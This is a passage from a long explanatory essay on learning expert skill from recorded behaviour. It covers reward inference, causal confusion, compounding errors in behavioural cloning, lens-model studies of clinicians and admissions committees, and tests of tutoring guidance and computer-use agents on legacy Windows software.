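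Applying the planner p to the reward R gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into either absurd explanation, so no genuine explanation can be much shorter than the absurd ones. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. Measured by program length, an accountant who competently pursues accurate accounts is therefore about as simple as one who wants false accounts and is thoroughly incompetent at producing them. An agent that adopted the second accountant's goal and pursued it competently would falsify the books.

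The theorem assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could contrive one in which the true explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones. The sign reversal is a problem even if that conjecture is false.

Yet people judge one another's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions, which don't come from observing behaviour. Examples might be "tired people make mistakes" and "accountants rarely want false accounts". A language model may have learned many such assumptions from human writing, which would make it better at interpreting recordings than the blank learner in the theorem. A developer can also ask the accountant about her Fridays. Her answer is useful evidence but isn't conclusive, because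 people's reports of their own values change with details as small as the order of the questions.

Behavioural cloning can leave out an expert's random mistakes, but it learns consistent ones. If the accountant makes random slips in 3% of cases, a model that always takes the most probable action will leave them out, which helps explain why some statistical models have outdone the experts they copied. If she always approves one favourite supplier's invoices unread, the model will learn to do the same.

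If an expert makes a systematic error, inferring her reward function instead of copying her actions does not remove it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that it does little harm if the expert's actions are noisier than the learner assumed, because the extra noise only rescales the inferred reward. When the error is systematic, the inferred reward is at best as good a guide as the expert's own behaviour, and "no amount of demonstrations removes this bias".

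### Information missing from the recording

An expert who makes no mistakes can still be impossible to copy. Suppose she reviews 1,000 files that all look alike, of which 100 are fraudulent. She learns which ones from a phone call that no software logs, and she escalates exactly those.

In the log, she escalated one file in ten, and nothing recorded there distinguishes those files from the rest. The best prediction a clone trained on the log can make is a 10% chance of escalation for every file. If it acts on that prediction by escalating 10% of files at random, it will on average catch 10 of the 100 frauds and escalate 90 honest files.

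| Policy | Files escalated | Frauds caught | Honest files escalated | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Clone escalating at random | 100 | 10 | 90 | 82% |
| Never escalating | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |

The clone matches the expert's escalation rate exactly, so a manager who checked only that rate would see nothing wrong. Yet it makes more wrong decisions than a rule that never escalates anything. If the clone escalates a share q of the files at random, the proportion of correct decisions is 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.8q, which falls as q rises.

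Accuracy is a poor measure if missing a fraud costs far more than checking an honest file. Let m be the cost of a missed fraud and f the cost of a needless check. Never escalating costs 100m, escalating everything costs 900f, and the random clone costs 90m + 90f. The clone's cost is nine-tenths of the first plus one-tenth of the second, so it is never lower than the cheaper of the two. Training on a million more files would only make the clone's estimate of the 10% escalation rate more precise.

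Real records are rarely so uninformative. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes hidden factors that the expert knows about, like the phone call, from those that affect her without her knowledge. For example, if a faulty autofill changes both her entry and the total on the next screen without her noticing, a clone should not try to copy the autofill's effects.

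*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the earlier steps of a trajectory to infer some of the information that the expert had but the learner can't observe. For example, if the expert opens a supplier's bank details only after a worrying call, a model can infer from that step what she probably heard. If her earlier steps contain no such clue, developers have to record the call or let the agent make one.

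### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A model can infer what the expert knew from her actions while she is the one acting. Once the clone is acting, the earlier steps in the history are its own. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shaking the foundations* that a model can reach false conclusions, which they call self-delusions, if it treats its own actions as evidence of what the expert knew.

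Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on her choices, but not on what she was told, correctly learns that each box is chosen half the time and that the chosen box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random. It then predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half, because the opened box always held the prize in its data.

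The model's error is to treat its own action as evidence, as if the expert had taken it. If the expert opens box 1, the probability that the prize is there, P(θ = 1 | a = 1), is 1. If the model opens box 1 without knowing where the prize is, the correct probability is P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)), which is still ½. The "do" marks an action imposed from outside the process that produced the data. Such an action can affect what happens next, but it is not evidence about what was already true.

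The clone in the fraud example could make the same error. In the recordings, every file the expert escalated was fraudulent. If she then froze the supplier's payments, the clone would learn to freeze payments after any escalation, including its own random ones, even though the supplier would be honest in nine out of ten of those cases.

In a second example from Ortega and colleagues, an expert chooses repeatedly among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

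Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, to a third of what they were (0.25/0.75). But the model also counts its own choice as if the expert had made it, which multiplies the odds by six (0.6/0.1). So losing on machine 3 doubles the odds in its favour. In two of three published runs of 20 rounds, the model settled on a wrong machine. When the researchers stopped it from counting its own choices as evidence, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

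Ortega and colleagues also describe a way to train the model out of this error. The model acts, and at each point an expert who knows the hidden fact says what she would have done. The expert must be available during training, because a fixed recording doesn't show what would have happened after the model departs from it. Another recording that starts with the model's action may come from a case with different hidden facts. The researchers called learning from recordings alone an open problem, and more recordings don't solve it.

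The effect is small when the screen shows enough to settle the hidden question, as it may in much routine software work, and more dangerous when the deciding fact is somewhere else. OpenCUA's agents could make this mistake because they receive a description of their own earlier actions at every step. Where a program can check the results, training a model on its own attempts, as in Qwen-CUA, should reduce the risk, because the model then learns what follows its own actions rather than an expert's.

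### Signs that accompany an action

Recording more detail to fill in missing information can make a clone worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from a camera showing both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded driver's behaviour very well. When the model drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model doesn't brake for a pedestrian. An identical model that can't see the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians instead, and drives well.

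In causal confusion, a model relies on something that accompanies the expert's action rather than on what caused it. An ordinary test on held-out recordings won't expose this, because the same misleading cue appears in them. It becomes a problem when the model's own actions determine what appears on the screen.

Office software often shows such signs. If a text box for the reason opens whenever the accountant starts to reject an invoice, a clone can learn to reject when the box is open without learning when to open it. OpenCUA pairs each click with an earlier frame, which leaves out some of these signs but still shows those that previous actions left on the screen.

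De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by also giving models the previous action in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the Atari games, a small number on the screen showed that action. Models given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as models without it or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted held-out expert moves better than the other models did, but scored lower when they played.

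They also discuss an experiment in which a different group trained models to drive in a realistic video game, this time without planting a misleading sign. One model also received the car's recent path. It predicted the recorded driving better than the model without this history, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other model. The collision figures varied a good deal between runs, but the distance and the number of times someone had to intervene also showed that the model with the history drove worse.

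A common form of causal confusion is learning to repeat the previous action, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. Work traces make this more likely because they contain long stretches of typing or scrolling. A model can predict most steps correctly by repeating the previous one and still miss the few points where the person decided to do something else, which are the points most likely to show her judgment.

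The way people stage recordings can also create a misleading sign. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and will then fail when somebody moves the bowl. In this case, more recordings would prevent the problem if they showed the bowl in different places.

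Hidden information makes misleading signs more likely. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), a vehicle's compass reading and the expert's steering both respond to wind that the learner can't observe. The compass reading therefore predicts the steering, although the expert doesn't use it. Similarly, in the invoice example, if the site manager always emailed the accountant after their calls, a clone might learn to reject the invoice when such an email arrived, but a clone that never rings the site will never receive one.

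De Haan and colleagues proposed a way to test which variables matter. They trained one model that could act on any subset of the available variables, then compared subsets by running the model in the task or by asking an expert about states where different subsets led to different actions. In the two control tasks, running the model for a few dozen episodes brought performance close to that of a model without the misleading variable. Asking the expert also helped there, but not in the Atari games. The researchers suspect that agreement with an expert is an imperfect measure of success.

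Extra detail can also help if it shows what the expert paid attention to. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people looked to steer a model away from irrelevant parts of the image. An eye tracker might show that the accountant read the words "site preparation" and ignored the supplier's logo, but it would also be a far more intrusive way to record her.

Most of these experiments used small models that learned a game or a robot task almost from scratch. A large language model has already learned from text that brake lights don't cause braking, so it may be less easily misled by familiar cues like this one. That earlier training is less likely to help with the quirks of one firm's accounting software.

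### Small errors over long tasks

A clone that has learned the right causes will still make occasional mistakes, and a mistake can put it in a situation the expert never faced. If it picks the wrong supplier from a list, the next screen may show a warning that never appeared in the accountant's recordings. Without an example to follow, it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations it learned from.

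*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) limits how much worse than the expert a clone can do. If a task has T steps, each step adds at most 1 to the total loss, and the clone departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the states the expert visits, then the clone's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most εT². Roughly, this is because the first mistake can come at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε each time, and can spoil up to T steps. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the limit is 0.1 for a task of ten steps and 10 for a task of a hundred. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that in some problems the excess loss does grow with the square of the task's length.

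An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without an error, and about an 83% chance over the 18.6 steps of an average OpenCUA task. To have a 90% chance over 100 steps, it would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time. These figures assume that the error rate stays constant and that one error doesn't make another more likely. An agent that notices and repairs its errors can still finish the task, so these figures aren't success rates.

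Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Developers first train a clone in the ordinary way and let it attempt the task. The expert then says what she would have done in each state the clone reached. The developers add her answers to the data, retrain the clone on everything collected so far, and repeat. The data gradually comes to include examples for the situations that the clone's own mistakes create.

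With enough rounds, DAgger can limit the extra cost to about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the clone itself reaches. Here u is the most extra cost that a single wrong step can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can usually recover in a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If the wrong step is a payment that nobody can reverse, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for ordinary cloning.

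Ross and colleagues found that DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. A human was the expert for the racing game, but the expert for Mario was a planning program that could answer any number of questions without human effort. An accountant serving as the expert would have to examine screen after screen that an agent had reached by mistake.

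Her answers wouldn't fix every other failure either. In the fraud example, she could ring the site about each file and give the right answer, but the clone still couldn't predict that answer from the file. Her answers could teach the clone that its own escalations don't prove fraud, without teaching it which files are fraudulent.

The quadratic penalty is a worst case, and under favourable conditions the penalty doesn't grow with the length of the task. If the whole task either succeeds or fails, the clone's chance of failing exceeds the expert's by at most εT, because εT is the most its chance of ever departing from the expert can be. This bound is linear in T rather than quadratic. Longer recordings also contain more steps to learn from. If the same skill applies at every step, ε may fall in proportion to 1/T, and then εT stays constant as tasks get longer. A developer with enough recordings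 of a consistent expert may then gain little from DAgger's extra questions.

This favourable case requires a model that could in principle match the expert in every state. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that this is often impossible in practice because the learner and the expert observe different things, as a self-driving car and a human driver do. The same problem arises when the model has no record of what the expert learned in the unlogged phone call. More recordings will then reduce the errors caused by too few examples, but not those caused by missing information, which can lead to a series of further mistakes.

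Recordings that include mistakes and their corrections provide some of what DAgger collects, without asking the expert more questions. When the accountant changes the cost code and then changes it back, the trace contains a screen with a wrong code and an example of how to correct it. A developer would want the model to imitate the correction but not the original change, so deleting the whole episode as redundant would waste the example. Skilled people make few mistakes, though, and their mistakes may not resemble an agent's. For example, an accountant rarely misjudges where a button is and clicks beside it, as an agent might.

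### What the theorems leave unmeasured

The 10% of fraudulent files and the 99% accuracy are invented figures, and the real ones can't be derived from theory. To find them for an accounts department, somebody would have to sample past decisions and check how many depended on a call, a conversation or a memory that the software didn't capture. They would also need to know how much harm a wrong step does before anyone notices it, and how often a colleague can undo it.

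Most experiments on causal confusion and compounding error use games, simulated driving and simple control tasks, where researchers can add or remove one piece of information and rerun the task thousands of times. Some of this is possible with office work. For example, a developer could hide the accountant's notes from one model and show them to another, then compare their decisions on new invoices. But running the models on live work would put real payments at risk, and the correct answer to a doubtful invoice may not be known until an audit months later, if ever.

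## Early experiments that modelled experts from their past decisions

Psychologists were fitting formulas to experts' past decisions decades before developers began recording screens. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, traces the idea back to at least 1923. That year, Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, suggested using a simple formula to analyse how corn judges made their decisions.

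The records in these studies contained much less than a work trace. For each case, they included a few numbers the expert had seen and the decision she reached, but none of the steps in between. The accountant's records might list each invoice's amount, the supplier's years with the firm and the number of earlier disputes, followed by "approve" or "reject". But the researchers often knew how each case had turned out, so they could check whether the expert was right as well as whether the formula agreed with her.

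### Formulas that beat the people they copied

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used the results of a personality test, the MMPI, to rate 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, which had already diagnosed them as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic.

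The test gives each patient 11 scores. For each clinician, Goldberg built a formula, b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₁x₁₁, where the x's are the scores and the b's are weights. He chose the weights that brought the formula closest to that clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses. Psychologists call this method judgmental bootstrapping.

Goldberg then measured the accuracy of the clinicians and their formulas by correlating their judgments with the diagnoses. A correlation is 0 when two sets of numbers are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. The average clinician scored 0.28 and the average formula 0.31, and 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the clinician they modelled. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only 86 profiles and tested them on the other 775 patients, they were still more accurate than the clinicians in 72% of comparisons.

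Goldberg's explanation was that people are inconsistent. A clinician who is tired or bored may rate the same profile differently on different days, and this random variation can only lower her accuracy. A formula that weighs the scores as she usually does removes the variation, because it gives the same scores the same rating every time.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians removed much of the inconsistency without any formula. The averaged ratings scored 0.35, and a formula fitted to them scored slightly lower, at 0.33. Averaging several experts' ratings therefore improved accuracy more than modelling one expert, but it required every expert to judge every case.

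Both methods did worse than learning from the diagnoses themselves. A formula fitted to the diagnoses scored 0.46, and a much simpler one, which added three of the test scores and subtracted two others, scored 0.44. The best of the 29 clinicians scored 0.39.

Dawes found a similar pattern in 1971, in admissions to the psychology department at the University of Oregon. In 1969, teaching staff had rated 111 graduate students who entered between 1964 and 1967, on a five-point scale from "dropped out in academic difficulty" to "outstanding". The admissions committee's original opinions of the students correlated only 0.19 with these ratings. A formula fitted to the committee's opinions, using an entrance-exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college, correlated 0.25 with them.

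The committee's figure is uncertain because the committee had changed its rating scale over the years, and Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students. With so few cases, the true correlation could easily lie between about −0.2 and 0.6. The study also covers only admitted students, so it can't show how well the committee judged the applicants it rejected.

### Arbitrary weights

Dawes at first explained these results much as Goldberg did, saying that the experts applied valid principles poorly and that the formula extracted those principles. A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), he withdrew this explanation, writing "I was wrong". He had asked an assistant to try formulas with randomly generated weights.

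Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the full comparison in 1974. They put the cues, the pieces of information available to the judge, on a common scale. They decided in advance whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction (better undergraduate grades, for instance, always raised it), then set the size of each weight at random. They built 10,000 such formulas for each task, and also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows average correlations with the true outcome, as Dawes reports them. The last column is for formulas fitted to known outcomes and tested on new cases.

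| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Formulas fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Staff ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

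In all four tasks, random weights did about as well as, or better than, weights taken from the experts' decisions, and equal weights did better than both. In three of the tasks, equal weights also beat formulas fitted to the outcomes. They did so for the students' grades because 90 students are too few to estimate ten weights reliably.

This happens because formulas of this kind give similar answers over a wide range of weights. If two cues, X and Y, are unrelated, the results of X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate 0.8, even though the first formula gives more weight to Y and the second to X. The correlation is even higher when the cues tend to rise and fall together, as exam scores and grades do.

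A formula may therefore beat the expert it was modelled on even if little of its accuracy comes from her judgement. In these tasks, most of the benefit came from adding up sensible cues consistently, and almost any positive weights worked. A developer whose model outperforms the person it copied would likewise need to compare it with a model that never saw her decisions before concluding that it had learned her skill.

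A formula can fit an expert's decisions closely without showing how the expert made them. In one laboratory task, people learned to estimate values that the experimenters had assigned to ellipses. The true rule multiplied the ellipse's features in pairs, but formulas that only added the features scored 0.89, while the people scored 0.84. Additive formulas fit so many processes that Dawes called them "lousy models of human judgment".

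The experts may still have helped by knowing which cues to look at. Dawes describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. They scored several features of each biopsy and then rated its overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' feature scores did predict survival. The doctors could see what mattered in a biopsy but were poor at combining it into an overall judgment. If accountants are similar, a record of which documents an accountant opened could be more useful than a list of her approvals and rejections.

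How researchers prepare the cues can also affect whether experts are more accurate than the formulas that model them. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 bank loan officers tried to identify which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios they had asked for. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, compared with 72% for formulas fitted to their answers, and 77% of the officers were more accurate than their own formulas. Goldberg then adjusted the ratios, because a few extreme values had distorted them, and refitted the formulas. After this change, 72% of the formulas were more accurate than the officers they modelled. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

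### Measuring what the formula misses

The lens model equation splits an expert's accuracy into a part that a formula can reproduce and a part that it can't. It needs two formulas that use the same cues, one fitted to the expert's judgments and one fitted to the true outcomes:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- r is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between her judgments and the outcomes.
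- Re is how well the outcome formula predicts the outcomes. The "e" stands for environment.
- Rs is how well the expert's formula predicts her own judgments. The "s" stands for subject, the person under study.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas, and so measures how closely her weighting of the cues matches the best weighting.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained.

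Suppose the accountant is more suspicious of certain invoices than her formula predicts. If her extra suspicion comes only from a bad mood, it won't be related to which invoices are wrong, and C will be close to zero. If those invoices also turn out worse than the outcome formula predicts, C will be positive. She must then be using valid information that her formula lacks, such as something she learned in a phone call to the site, or combining the cues in a way that adding them up can't reproduce.

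Goldberg reports that for his average clinician, over the whole sample, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The first term is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or about 0.24. The second is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.05. They add up to 0.29, which matches the clinicians' actual accuracy of 0.28 apart from rounding and averaging.

The formula that replaces the clinician is perfectly consistent, so Rs becomes 1 and the second term disappears. Accuracy is then G·Re, or 0.31. Consistency adds 0.07, and losing whatever the formula couldn't reproduce subtracts 0.05, so the formula is slightly more accurate than the clinician.

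In one of the seven groups of patients, however, the clinicians scored 0.20 and their formulas only 0.13, because almost half of the clinicians' accuracy came from the second term. G was only 0.24 in that group, while C was 0.19. Pooling the clinicians' ratings raised C over the whole sample from 0.08 to 0.13, so some of what the formulas missed was judgment that the clinicians shared.

*Determinants of linear judgment*, a 2007 working paper by Karelaia and Hogarth, combined results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers. The average C was 0.05. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and replacing them with their formulas would have raised it to 0.64. The version published in 2008 covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers.

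The average C of 0.05 is weak evidence that formulas miss very little, because many of the tasks could hardly have produced a higher figure. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, and in most the experimenter gave the judges their cues. Goldberg's clinicians, for example, saw only the 11 test scores and couldn't talk to the patient, so their C could reflect only unusual ways of combining those scores. Karelaia and Hogarth also set C to zero where an experimental paper did not report it.

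C was higher in tasks closer to professional work. It averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. It averaged 0.13 when judges had to find or work out the cues themselves, and 0.03 when they were given the cues. Karelaia and Hogarth think the judges who found their own cues were relying on information that the researchers had left out of the formulas. At the levels of Re and Rs typical for experts, a C of 0.17 adds about 0.06 to the correlation between their judgments and the true outcome, which is modest but can cancel much of what a formula gains from consistency.

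A later meta-analysis, Kaufmann and Wittmann's *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016), supports the same conclusion less strongly. It left out studies in which judges received feedback, since people at work seldom get it. Formulas did better than the judges in 42 of 52 tasks. The average gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, which is statistically compatible with no gain. The pattern changed when Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error, and they found no clear evidence that the gain depends on expertise.

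None of these studies allowed experts to phone someone for more information if they decided partway through a case that the file was inadequate. In nearly all of them, each case also ended with a single rating or prediction, so they provide little evidence about work in which one step determines what the expert sees next.

### From interviews to flight logs

In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists built expert systems, programs that applied large sets of if-then rules to a specialist problem. One of the best known, MYCIN, recommended antibiotics for serious infections, using several hundred rules that its builders at Stanford University had worked out with physicians. To get the rules for an expert system, interviewers known as knowledge engineers would ask an expert how she made decisions, write her answers as rules, run the rules on test cases and go back to her with the mistakes.

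Getting rules from experts was slow, and the experts often couldn't state them, as Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge would predict. They left out steps they no longer noticed, or gave a textbook procedure that they didn't follow in practice. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, and others came to regard getting knowledge out of experts as the main obstacle to building expert systems, and it became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

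Behavioural cloning uses recordings of experts at work and, according to Bain and Sammut, tries to avoid questioning them about their behaviour. In a 1992 flight-simulator experiment, Sammut and colleagues applied it to a skill that pilots exercise too quickly to explain as they go.

The three pilots took off and climbed to 2,000 feet, levelled out, and turned right. They then made a long left turn back towards the runway, lined up with it, descended, and landed. The researchers divided every flight into these seven stages and gave each stage its own rules for the elevators (which raise or lower the nose), the rollers (which bank the plane), the thrust and the flaps. They kept the three pilots' logs separate because pilots can fly the same route differently. One might hold a steady height with the throttle, for example, and another with the elevators.

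The resulting autopilot could fly the whole plan, from take-off to landing. In the left turn, one rule banked the plane and another pulled the nose up as the bank grew steeper. The rules had no explicit link, but they produced a coordinated turn because each responded to the other's effect on the plane.

The autopilot flew smoothly, without many of the pilots' slips and corrections, and the researchers called this a "clean-up effect". Donald Michie and two colleagues had seen the same effect in 1990. Goldberg's formulas did something similar when they removed the clinicians' inconsistency.

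But the clean-up depended on more than imitation. The researchers pruned each rule until it could no longer control the plane, then kept the smallest version that still worked. They were selecting rules by whether the plane flew properly, which they could not have determined from the pilots' logs alone. They had also written by hand the code that decided when one stage ended and the next began, so the clone learned how to carry out a turn but not when to start one.

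The clones performed badly when the starting position changed or something disturbed the plane. Bain and Sammut attribute this largely to the clones' lack of goals, since rules that only link situations to actions provide no other way to reach the same result. The pruning may have worsened the problem, because some of the movements it removed showed a pilot recovering from a mistake. Adding disturbances to the training flights helped somewhat.

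A later remedy, a method called CHURPS that Bain and Sammut describe, brought back the interview in a much shorter form. The expert gives each control a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly it affects each goal, such as speed or height, which is easier than explaining how she flies. A program uses the numbers to work out which control to use in each situation, including when a control has failed, and a learning program condenses the results into rules. The method worked on the same flight simulator and on a simulated steel mill.

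### Whose judgment is worth copying

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that whether an expert's intuition deserves trust depends largely on two conditions. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment, and Klein for studying skilled professionals such as fire commanders. They agreed that the surroundings must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and that the person must have had a good opportunity to learn those regularities through practice and feedback. A pilot who misjudges a landing finds out within seconds, but a clinician may never learn whether a diagnosis was right. If either condition is missing, an expert's confidence is not a good reason to trust their intuition.

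The same person can meet these conditions in one part of her job but not in another. If the accountant rejects a valid invoice, the supplier will complain within days, but if she approves a false one, she may never hear about it. Her record would contain both kinds of decision in the same format, and a clone would learn from both equally.

The lens model studies partly support the emphasis on feedback. Karelaia and Hogarth found that in 163 tasks where people could learn over repeated trials, the average correlation between people's judgments and the outcomes rose by 0.18. But people learned best when they were told how the cues related to the outcome, and there was no evidence that seeing the outcomes alone helped. Judges who started as experts were not significantly more accurate, although they applied their own methods more consistently once the analysis allowed for differences between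 the tasks. Years of experience are therefore a weak reason for choosing whom to record.

Goldberg recommended copying the expert only where nobody has reliable records of outcomes, because a formula fitted to outcomes does better when such records exist. But experts in those jobs may also have had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Copying therefore makes most sense when the expert received feedback that was never recorded. One of Goldberg's examples is a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre, who occasionally hears what happened to a caller. These reports are too scattered to fit a formula to, but they may have shaped the judgments that a formula would copy.

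## Experiments on whether recorded behaviour carries tacit knowledge

Goldberg derived his formulas only from test scores and ratings. Researchers can now train a model on a tutor's whole reply, every version of a program, or a pathologist's path across a slide. To test whether such a record carries tacit knowledge, they need to compare models that differ only in whether they were trained on it, since a language model's earlier training already covers a good deal of tutoring and pathology. They also need to measure how good the models' decisions are, because a model can resemble an expert just by copying her manner.

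### What experts say and what they do

Two research groups compared instructions based on what experts said with instructions that a language model derived from what experts did, and got opposite results.

Cho and colleagues, whose GPT-4o guidance helped novice maths tutors, used excerpts from real lessons with pupils in grades one to five, each ending with a pupil's mistake. In one problem, Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the pupil answers that he has ten left. A novice tutor had replied during the lesson, and an earlier research team later asked expert tutors what they would have said instead. GPT-4o received 320 of these excerpts with both replies and described how the experts seemed to decide what to say. Its guidance was compared with the earlier team's, which condensed interviews with four expert tutors into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify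 the intention behind it.

GPT-4o then replied to 122 new mistakes using each set of guidance. Its replies received scores from 0 to 10 for being useful, caring and human-sounding. The average score was 0.246 points higher with the guidance from the excerpts than with the interview framework.

The effect on people was larger. Cho and colleagues recruited novices online and analysed replies from about 90 in each group, with each person replying to five mistakes. Novices without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts on usefulness and caring. Those with the interview framework scored 0.43 below, and those with GPT-4o's guidance scored about the same as the experts. The two guided groups differed by 0.517 points.

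Most of the improvement was in tone. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, its own guidance raised the caring score by 0.448 compared with the interview framework, while the gain of 0.170 in usefulness was not statistically significant. When novices wrote them, the gain in caring was 0.818, and usefulness again did not differ significantly. GPT-4o's guidance was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and to end with encouragement. About 60% of the replies from novices who used it began with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The interview framework mentions encouragement as only one of many possible strategies.

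Expert tutors could surely have told an interviewer that tutors should be encouraging. They may have thought it too obvious to mention, or the interviewers may have been more interested in how they diagnosed mistakes. Either way, it would be what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words but don't. The excerpts contained something that the interviews missed, but this is weak evidence that the excerpts contained anything the experts were unable to say.

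Another comparison also suggests that the guidance from the excerpts was about teaching maths as well as being kind. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o two sets of general tips on correcting students, taken from the websites of a college and a university. Overall, the tips did about as well as the guidance from the excerpts. But the guidance scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher on usefulness, and one set of tips scored higher on caring.

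Some of that usefulness may have come from what GPT-4o had already learned about maths lessons in training. The excerpts still helped, because replies based on guidance written without them scored 0.284 points lower overall, though this figure combines tone with teaching. The result also depended on the model, since the interview framework worked better than guidance from the excerpts with Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model.

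GPT-4o wrote the guidance and many of the replies, and it also scored the replies. The main results held when Cho and colleagues had Grok, a model from another company, do the scoring, and when they had newer Claude models carry out every stage. Eight people with tutoring experience also rated 40 of the replies. Their rankings correlated 0.71 with GPT-4o's overall and 0.79 for caring, but only 0.54 for usefulness, the score that comes closest to measuring a tutor's judgment.

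GPT-4o also scored almost level with the expert tutors when it had no guidance, and 0.675 points above them when it had guidance from the excerpts. It may have been that good at replying to a single mistake, but the scale may also miss much of what makes an expert tutor better. Nobody measured whether a pupil went on to get the sum right.

The experts' replies weren't recordings of ordinary work either, because the experts wrote them on request from a short transcript and never saw how the pupil responded. Recordings of real lessons would include hurried replies, but also the pupil's next answer, which might show whether a reply had helped. GPT-4o could also compare each expert's reply with a novice's, which isn't possible with the accountant's log because no trainee decided on the same invoice.

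Cho and colleagues found that scores were unsteady when GPT-4o had only one to three excerpts, then rose and levelled off as they added more. They take this as evidence that the model learned how the experts decided instead of copying their style. However, a model could also need several examples to pick up a style, so this pattern doesn't show which of the two GPT-4o did.

Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026), in *LegacyWorld*, found that instructions from experts worked better than instructions a model wrote from a recording of an expert. They tested computer-use agents on 28 Windows tasks, many of them in old business and medical software, such as adding a patient to a dental practice's records. One set of instructions drew on people who knew the programs. For the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote out the steps from a single screen recording of an expert doing the task correctly. After each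 run, a program checked whether the agent had produced the right result and whether it had changed anything it shouldn't have. The table gives the number of tasks out of 28.

| Agent's model | Completed correctly, expert-written steps | Completed correctly, steps from recording | Wrong or unintended result, expert-written steps | Wrong or unintended result, steps from recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
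| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The four agents that could do a fair number of the tasks each completed five to eight fewer when given the steps from the recording. The agents didn't cause more damage, because the extra failures mostly left the records unchanged. Each agent tried each task only once with each set of instructions, so a difference of one or two tasks means little, but four drops of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

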